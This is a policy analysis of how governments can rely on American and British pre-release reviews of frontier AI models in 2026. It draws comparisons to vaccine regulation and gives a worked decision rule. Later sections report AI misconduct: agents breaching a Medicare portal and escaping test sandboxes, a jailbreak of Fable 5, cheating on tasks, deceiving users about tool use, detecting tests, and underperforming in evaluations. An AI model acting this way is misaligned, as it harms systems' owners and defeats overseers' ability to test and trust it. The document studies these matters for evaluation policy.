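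No single office is in charge. Axios reported that officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review, and Gao names the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary as the three leaders. The order requires the three departments only to consult the Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre CAISSI, still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials wanted national security agencies to handle these questions. This was probably the worse choice for other countries, because intelligence agencies are much less used to publishing their work than a standards body is.

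The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model might score low on it and still help somebody make a biological weapon, or deceive its users. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A country whose firms mostly use downloaded models, many of them Chinese, would learn nothing about those models from the American reviews, even if it could read them all.

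The benchmark and its thresholds are classified, but according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the framework is not, so the administration could publish it. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 4 August that the administration had no plans to do so. By September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking for publication, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that most open-source developers had not seen the text either. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the administration had still not released the framework, ten weeks after finishing it.

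### Eighteen days without foreign access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations, for use in defending computer systems. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

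The legal instrument was an "is-informed letter", in which the department tells one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, called this use of export controls unprecedented. An essay on a Harvard Law Review blog described the export rules as a strained fit, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items in May 2025.

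The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests of the technique, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, the order withheld very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no account to compare with the company's.

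Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. American organizations began to regain access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a Reuters report, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman linked the closer oversight of new models to fears that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern could misuse them.

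The US government and Britain's AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Three days after release, the US government cut off foreigners' access to the model without giving a public reason. A ministry in another country that had taken the tests as reassurance would have lost both that reassurance and the model. Countries that relied on FDA's vaccine reviews had not faced the risk that FDA would disable doses already in their clinics.

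### Partnership or licence

Both the order's text and the companies' conduct support calling the system voluntary. Anthropic had worked with American officials on pre-release testing for almost two years. After the controls ended, it also offered them earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the framework.

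The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence apart from the Anthropic order is GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to launch the model openly, but on 26 June it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The government has no power to approve models, but according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had meanwhile written that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

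Conner wrote both the Lawfare article and the paper from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and harsh critic of the administration, so the two are not independent sources. But others reached similar conclusions. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really refuse once officials see a security risk in its model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

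The think tank is less convincing when it treats the export controls as a warning to companies that fail to comply. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch and still received the order. OpenAI could learn from this that the government might stop a model even after its developer had cooperated, which is still a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask. So for these two companies, in June and July, the system worked much like a licence, but without the parts that protect the applicant, such as a known standard and a decision with reasons. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process.

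A country that hopes to rely on the American review can infer different things from a model's release under the two readings. If the framework is really voluntary, a release shows nothing about the model's safety, because the developer may have skipped the review or released the model despite a bad result. If the framework is a licence in practice, a release shows that some officials were satisfied on a question about cyberattacks, by a standard that outsiders cannot see. Under either reading, a release is not a finding that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

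### Release dates and the 30-day window

The table covers the two releases that the government interrupted or limited in the summer of 2026. It includes no Google model, and two releases are too few to establish a pace for the year.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous row | Outside testing or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June | – | Safeguard tests in the "weeks" before launch |
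| OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to trusted partners | 26 June | 17 | Officials learned of its capabilities beforehand |
| Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 1 July | 5 | 18 days under export controls |
| Axios reports clearance for GPT-5.6's broad launch | 8 July | 7 | 12 days in limited preview |

The 30-day window could not have applied to Fable 5, which came out a week after the order. If both models had received full 30-day reviews, the reviews would have overlapped by 13 days. If a new covered model came out every 17 days, testers would have an average of about 1.8 models under review at once (30 ÷ 17), not counting any from Google or Meta.

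In practice the government moved faster, taking 18 days to lift the controls on Fable 5 and 12 to clear GPT-5.6. That is about as long as Latin American regulators took to decide on a COVID-19 vaccine. But the Fable 5 decision concerned one known bypass of a model the government had already tested, and OpenAI had briefed officials before the GPT-5.6 preview began, so neither case shows how long a thorough first review would take. For Fable 5's launch, Anthropic gives only a total of "thousands of hours" across government, private and in-house testers, which could mean many people working for a few days or a few people working for months.

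Capabilities also change while testers work. The Center for AI Safety reports that Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance work, to a professional standard. The best model in October 2025 completed 2.5%. The best score therefore rose more than sixfold in eight months, doubling about every three months. At that rate, it would rise by about a quarter during a 30-day review. This is only a rough guide, because one model can produce a jump in scores on one test, and no percentage can keep doubling for long. The rate is still much faster than the eight-month doubling that AISI reported for some skills in 2025.

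Developers set part of this pace themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is longer than the American review window. A company that can wait that long by choice could presumably also wait for an outside tester, though it would lose ground if its rivals did not wait, and Anthropic's pause does not bind them.

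OpenAI accepted its June delay with less enthusiasm. It called the limited preview a short-term step and objected to making this kind of government access the long-term default. Both companies asked for a predictable process, which would also help foreign governments, since they would at least know when an American review was due to end.

### What another government could read

A foreign official looking for the American finding on Fable 5 could read only one sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The sentence is the developer's paraphrase and gives no method or results. It covers only the safeguards, not what the model could do if someone got past them. Even in early 2021, a sponsor's one-line summary of FDA's opinion would not have been enough for a vaccine regulator.

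The official could also read the executive order, Lutnick's post and the companies' announcements, but not the benchmark, the threshold for a covered model or the framework. Much of this secrecy predates the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the results either.

The order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" and does not mention other governments. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Even a trusted partner would get the model rather than the review. Access to the model would help a country with its own testers, but Britain's AISI, which has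 some of the best, lost access to new models for 17 days that autumn after a request to withhold them from Britain. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an Indian policy newsletter, treats the American system as a question of sovereignty, because within weeks of the order Washington had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

More information was public from METR, a private nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. A ministry planning to let Sol write software could act on that finding, but it could not find out whether anyone had run the American government's cyber benchmark on Sol, or how Sol had scored.

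## Seventeen days without British testing, and the countries that test nothing

In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that Britain's AISI had not tested. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had examined them. Washington reportedly dropped the request in October, but for a few weeks Britain, which has one of the best testing bodies in the world, was partly in the position of a country with none. Most countries had no testing body, and if they relied on anyone's review, it was a British or American one.

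### From the release of Mythos 5.1 to the White House's reversal

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in early September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) report that this was the first time the company had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) before a release. Anthropic offered the model only to certain American organizations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. In the same week, AISI tested Astra, a new OpenAI model that OpenAI classed as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI still worked closely with companies, including Anthropic, but did not explain why AISI had been given access to Astra and not Mythos 5.1.

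Politico offered an explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. Two days earlier, President Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but Jones and Stan name only Mythos 5.1.

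A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That appears to conflict with AISI's work on the safeguards of Fable 5 before its launch in June, unless American testers had gone first each time.

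The security argument has some force, because a model that is very good at finding flaws in software is dangerous while the flaws remain, and a government will want to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software and would have stayed exposed for longer. The argument is also better at justifying a delay for customers than for testers. If AISI gets a model only after the launch, it can still warn people, but the developer has missed the easiest time to fix problems.

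On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented by then.

The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The request must have come before the first report, and Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than two weeks when Politico published. If Anthropic held the model back until the reversal, AISI went without it for at least five weeks. The reversal removed an obstacle, but each company could still decide what to send.

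### What a British law could have changed

AISI had no legal power to demand access to Mythos 5.1, and ministers had shown little urgency about granting it. On 8 July the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, and that AISI already received recent models before release from developers including Google DeepMind. In August Britain had still not announced mandatory testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

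After the September dispute, that reliance on goodwill looked riskier. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in Britain's safeguards. It also found that nothing guaranteed action when AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. So even if AISI has access to a model and finds a serious problem, Britain has no dedicated power to stop its release.

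If Parliament had made testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI could have responded to a voluntary request from the White House by saying that they were legally bound to share their models. Such a law would have helped much less against a binding American order, like the export controls of June, because a company that cannot obey both governments would probably obey its own and leave the British market. The committee pointed out that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

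A condition on sales would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it in Britain. But an attacker who obtained the model, or found a way around its safeguards, could have used it against British targets from anywhere.

### The letter of 29 November

Seven weeks after the reported reversal, AISI's two directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this. They also saw evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

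Burnham read out two passages of the letter at a parliamentary hearing on 30 November and published it the same day. Any government could now read the British testers' general view, which is more than the American administration had offered. But a warning about the direction of the whole field does not help a ministry decide whether to let its hospitals use a particular model next week, because it includes no score for that model, no account of its safeguards and no conditions for using it.

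A newspaper abroad slightly misreported even this short letter. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted the institute as saying that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that Burnham said this himself, between two quotations. In the passage he had just read, the directors said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go. An official abroad who relied on the news report would have thought AISI had made a firmer judgement than it did.

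Burnham also set out four principles for an agreement he hopes to reach in 2027, when Britain leads the G20. They were human control, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presented human control as the core of the plan. Independent verification is the principle that matters most to countries that rely on others' reviews. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, where they could examine a model during training instead of waiting for the company to send them a copy.

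That would be a large improvement on AISI's position in September, but it was only a proposal. The G20 leaders are not due to meet under British leadership until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked him whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that some people in the industry had told him they wanted governments to intervene. His answer is only mildly encouraging, because it is easier for a company to support intervention in general than to admit a foreign inspector.

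### Finance ministers and British banks

The first Claude Mythos model had already alarmed governments that had no part in testing it. Jones reports crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that somebody could use the technology to attack the global financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the model "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers". Jones does not connect the meetings to any British or American test result.

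Ministers can reasonably call a meeting because of a developer's announcement, but they need more information to decide what banks should do afterwards. For example, whether banks must repair a known flaw within two days or two weeks depends on how often the model breaks into a defended network, how long that takes and how much skill its user needs. A public tester could have given these figures to every central bank at once.

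In late November the Bank of England also warned of risks from frontier models, The Straits Times reported. Burnham told Parliament that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. There was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry that had forced services offline the week before. Of these reactions, only Burnham's openly relied on findings from a testing body, which belonged to his own government.

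His attack figures suggest that a country without model testers could, on its own, ask companies and public offices to report attacks and watch for a sudden rise. The count would be rough, because investigators who have started looking for signs of AI will find more of them, and it would come too late to prevent the first attacks. But it would at least measure attacks in the country that has to respond.

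British banks had a different problem with Mythos 5.1. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments that want to assess a model, for outside evaluators who test its safety, and for security staff who use it to find and fix flaws. Banks mainly need the last kind. Anthropic restricted access to American organizations, which excluded British banks at launch unless they had an American subsidiary that qualified. American companies on the list could use the model to search their own systems for flaws.

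A test report from AISI would not have made up for that. A bank could have learned from it how capable an attacker with Mythos 5.1 might be, but to find the weak points in its own payment software, the bank needed the model or someone willing to run it on the bank's behalf. In September British banks had neither the model nor an AISI assessment of it. They had some warning that this could happen. The US government had cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 in June and restored access only after what *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) describes as a cyber review.

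### The breach of an Australian health portal

Australia learned in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had broken into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

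Australia has an AI Safety Institute, so it is not one of the countries that test nothing. On 25 May, weeks before the breach, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an agreement with it to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings. Such an agreement helps both institutes test better, but it does not require a company in California to tell the Australian government when one of its agents gets into a government system.

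The delay lasted at least two months, since the breach came no later than 30 June and the government heard no earlier than 1 September. By comparison, the makers of WHO-listed vaccines had to report serious side effects within 15 days. The portal's operators could have used those two months to fix the flaw, check what the agent had accessed and look for similar flaws elsewhere.

Reviews before release may also come too late to prevent this sort of harm. In July OpenAI disclosed that, while it was testing its models' hacking skills, they had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eWeek, they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the test environment. A Meta model exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test by a security firm. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks,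 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure internal environments. A foreign ministry that pays attention to a model only once it launches would miss these incidents.

On 9 October Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. That should keep American officials better informed, but it helps Australia only if those officials or the developer pass the report on promptly. The British MPs found the same gap in Britain, where no law requires developers to disclose incidents.

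### What the institute network and the EU's AI Office could supply

The international network of AI institutes is the most obvious source of a shared review, and AISI gives away many of the tools for one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes, and evaluators in the United States, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. In June AISI also released parts of the wider set of research tools behind its evaluations. At the end of that month Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI.

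Free testing software is most useful for models that anyone can download. A small institute with Inspect, some rented computing power and a few good engineers can test a Chinese open-weight model the week it comes out, without asking the developer or the US government. *Guardrails for growth* predicts that the low cost of such models will speed their spread around the world, so these tests would cover a large share of what poorer countries use. Members could also divide the models among themselves and publish the results. A ministry could use those results to decide whether to build a public service on a model, even though a downloadable model cannot be recalled after release.

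For closed models like Mythos 5.1, the network has no more power than its members. If Anthropic gives a model only to American testers, Kenya, Japan and Singapore can't test it, even with excellent software.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model starting in August 2026. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

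These powers do not amount to licensing, because a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval. They apply to models on the European market and probably do not cover a model that a company offers only to American organizations, so the AI Office would have struggled to demand Mythos 5.1 in September. The Act also protects trade secrets and other confidential information that officials obtain, which limits what a government outside the EU could expect to read.

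| Possible reviewer | Power to demand a closed model | What a government elsewhere could use |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | None | Published research, free test software, and findings shared by agreement, as with Australia |
| International network | None of its own | Common methods and the results of joint exercises |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Whatever the Commission publishes |

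The AI Office could help other countries most by publishing a short finding, with trade secrets removed, after each evaluation. A ministry in Ghana or Peru could then benefit from a legal power that it could never itself enforce against an American company.

### Reading a result, and having none

When a public tester has published a result, a government can properly rely on it by checking whether it holds for the government's own situation. To do that, the government needs to know which version of the model was tested and whether the safeguards were on. For hacking skills, it also needs to know how much computing the tester used. AISI warned that lower-budget tests may understate the danger, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*.

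An invented example shows how large that effect can be. If a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts the budget allows | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | 99% |

A tester who can afford only ten attempts will probably see the model fail every time, but an attacker who can afford a hundred will almost certainly get in. A ministry that reads only "the model did not breach the network" might conclude that its own network is safe, when the result mostly reflected the tester's budget.

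A government outside Britain could learn from the press that AISI had tested Astra. That is some comfort, because a competent tester might have found a serious fault and the developer might have fixed it. But the government cannot check which version AISI tested, with what safeguards or on what budget, unless AISI publishes those details. Otherwise it is trusting AISI's reputation and OpenAI's willingness to act on what AISI found.

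Mythos 5.1 launched with no British test results. American officials may have had results of their own, but the administration had not published even the framework for its reviews. A ministry in that position can use the developer's own report, look for tests by private evaluators, or keep the model out of sensitive systems until somebody has examined it. It should not describe any of these as reliance on a public review.

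A foreign official who finds nothing on AISI's website can't tell from that alone whether AISI tested the model and raised no alarm or never received it. AISI's silence is weak evidence that it found nothing terrible if it had full access, but no evidence if it never received the model. Other governments could tell the difference in September only because journalists had found out about the missing test. AISI could remove the doubt with little effort by publishing, on the day of each major release, whether it had tested the model, in which version and for how long.

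## Where the vaccine precedent fits AI releases and where it fails

Relying on someone else's vaccine review worked best for a country that had no other vaccine, could read the review and could decide which doses entered. Hardly any government is in that position with a frontier model. The vaccine cases are still a good guide for a government choosing what its own ministries and public hospitals may run, but they help much less with keeping a model out of the country.

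### Seven conditions compared

| Condition | COVID-19 vaccines | Frontier models in 2026 | Does the precedent carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence file | WHO gave 101 countries access to at least one dossier | Developers' own reports and some private test results | Not yet |
| Agreed measure of success | Illness among vaccinated people compared with a placebo group | No common scale for danger or for failed safeguards | Only for narrow tests |
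| Independent reviewer with secure access | Regulators with legal powers, and WHO by agreement | AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre by developers' consent, the EU AI Office by law | Partly |
| Cost of waiting | Deaths, often with no other vaccine available | Usually the difference between the new model and the last one | For some defensive uses |
| Power to refuse entry | Strong, because doses cross a border | Weak outside public purchasing | Mostly not |
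| Ability to withdraw | Unused doses only | Immediate for hosted models, impossible for downloaded copies | Depends on the model |
| Fit to local conditions | Variants, age, storage, monitoring | Language, local software, staff who can supervise | Yes |

The lack of a shared file is probably the easiest gap to close. WHO's portal let regulators read confidential dossiers without making them public, and AI testers could share their reports the same way. Meanwhile, a ministry can read what private testers publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports. In November 2026 it listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon. Gray Swan keeps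 its questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents a ministry from checking them.

An agreed measure is harder to create. Officials in Peru and France could read the same 95% efficacy figure for Pfizer's vaccine and understand the same thing. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Governments therefore had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily other people could find the technique. The jailbreak behind the June order would presumably have scored low for the advantage it gave attackers,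 since weaker models found the same flaws.

Companies that set the hazard scale for their own failures have a conflict of interest. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, would have government agencies set the hazard levels instead, as they do for nuclear facilities, and publish them within six months. But a hazard scale measures only danger, whereas vaccine trials also measured benefit. A general-purpose model has no single benefit to measure, because a bank, a school and a hospital use it for different things.

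Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about drug-style approval in general in *An FDA for AI?*. Carpenter (2024) lists ways this approach fits AI badly, including that the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and risks may spread from one system to another. A government can reduce the first problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether one version of a model is good enough for one task in its hospitals.

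Withdrawal is in one way easier for AI than for vaccines. Nobody can take back an injection, but a developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But the relying country does not control that decision and may lose a model it wanted to keep. The US government cannot take away a model that has been downloaded, but no reviewer can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

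Local conditions matter in much the same way in both fields. Congo could use Europe's estimate of the clotting risk but had to work out the vaccine's benefits for itself. Likewise, a hospital can use a British finding about how well a model writes exploits but must check whether its own records system has the flaws the model exploits.

### A rule for relying now or reviewing first

A government choosing between relying on a reference reviewer at once and doing its own review first can compare two quantities. It should rely now if

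D × L > p × q × H

where:

- D is the number of days by which a local review would delay use;
- L is the net loss per day of delay, meaning the benefit the country misses minus any harm it avoids by not using the product yet;
- p is the chance that the reference verdict is wrong for this country;
- q is the chance that the country's own review would catch the error, if there is one;
- H is the harm the country would avoid by refusing the product after catching the error.

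The left side is the harm from waiting, and the right side is the harm a local review can be expected to prevent. Neither side includes errors that the local review would miss, because they do the same harm either way. Both sides must use the same unit, such as deaths or money.

The numbers in the following examples are invented. In the vaccine example, a country could start vaccinating tomorrow and prevent 10 deaths a day. Its own review would take 30 days. There is a 5% chance that the reference verdict is wrong for this country, perhaps because a new variant has spread there. If the verdict is wrong, the review has a 40% chance of detecting the error. Refusing the vaccine in that case would save 2,000 lives, because the country could use a better one.

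In the AI example, a government is deciding whether to let companies and public offices use a new hosted model now or after a 20-day local review. The new model is worth $200,000 a day more to them than the old one. There is a 10% chance that the reference reviewer overestimated the safeguards. If so, there is a 30% chance that local reviewers would find the mistake, and refusing the model would then prevent $200 million of damage from cyberattacks.

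| Invented case | Cost of waiting | Harm a review would prevent, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, doses ready | 30 × 10 = 300 deaths | 5% × 40% × 2,000 = 40 deaths | Rely now |
| Vaccine, doses arrive on day 27 | 3 × 10 = 30 deaths | 40 deaths | Review first |
| AI model | 20 × $0.2m = $4m | 10% × 30% × $200m = $6m | Review first |
| AI model that attackers can reach from abroad | $4m | 10% × 30% × $40m = $1.2m | Rely now |
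| AI model that its developer replaces on day 17 | $4m | 10% × 30% × $100m = $3m | Rely now |

When doses are ready, the case for relying on the WHO listing is strong, because waiting would make sense only if the chance of a wrong verdict exceeded 37.5%. If the doses arrive late, as many COVAX shipments did, the country should do its own review, since most of it wouldn't delay vaccination. The AI result is much closer and would reverse if the new model were worth more than $300,000 a day.

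The fourth row assumes that criminals could reach the model through foreign accounts, or download another that is just as capable, so refusing it would prevent only a fifth of the damage. Some firms would use foreign accounts too, which lowers the cost of waiting, but relying would still be better even if that cost fell by half, to $2 million. Although the model is no safer in this case, a ban would protect few people, so the government might do better to study the model while people use it and warn them about what it finds.

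An AI model's availability abroad does not change the harm a country could suffer from using it in its own systems. For example, an AI agent can delete patient records only in hospitals that run it. A government should therefore weigh the benefits and harms separately for its own systems and for public access, and may reasonably reach opposite decisions.

In the last row, the developer replaces the model before the review ends, and half of the harm carries over because the successor has the same weakness. If none of it carried over, the review would prevent nothing. A country that always took 20 days to review models that were replaced after 17 days would never use a current one. With these numbers, that would cost the country about $73 million a year, which might still be worth paying for the most sensitive systems. The country could also start its reviews earlier, as WHO did with Pfizer's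 data, if the developer allowed it.

The rule fails when a country has nobody who could spot an error, because q is then close to zero and the rule supports relying on almost any verdict. So the government must also refuse any product whose likely benefits do not outweigh its likely harms, given everything it knows. In April 2021, Brazil's states could not show that Sputnik V met this test. The rule also does not account for the chance that a local review wrongly rejects a good product.

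Officials will be guessing most of these numbers. A minister who wants the model can always choose an estimate of the daily loss from delay that is high enough to justify approving it. If officials write their guesses down, other people can at least see which one the decision depended on.

### How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

The chance of a wrong verdict depends partly on how much a test can show. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests and in real use. Models can find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, and in experiments some have performed below their ability in tests. The report cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

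In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI directly measured the gap between how models behave in pre-release tests and in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders counted bad replies, such as those that deceived the user about which tools the model had used. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

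For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble in the past, were right 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each problem would stay as common as in the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation's worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers could reduce.

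Old reviews can be useful to a country that relies on them, because the previous model's record seems to be a fair first guess at a new model's everyday misbehaviour. That record is a much worse guide to anything the new model can do for the first time, and governments worry mostly about new abilities.

Simulations can also miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Vaccine trials had the same limitation, and doctors recognized the clots linked to AstraZeneca's vaccine only after millions of vaccinations.

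Unlike a vaccine, an AI model can often detect that it is being tested. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests, but it also mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that can identify tests when asked may not behave differently during them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model could invalidate a test's result if it changes its behavior because it suspects a test. But if the task itself causes the suspicion, the model would be just as suspicious in real use, so the test would still be informative.

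More realistic tests seem to make models less likely to suspect they are being tested. GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspicion about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real ones. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which may be a good thing.

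These findings provide little evidence about hacking, the one ability that the American benchmark covers. The main study left out business customers and OpenAI's coding product. A separate experiment with coding agents was promising, but it used only traffic from OpenAI's own staff. Taylor (2026), who set up the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the capacity to check AI systems is falling further behind their abilities. In October, AISI published technical guidance on gaps in testing, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026).

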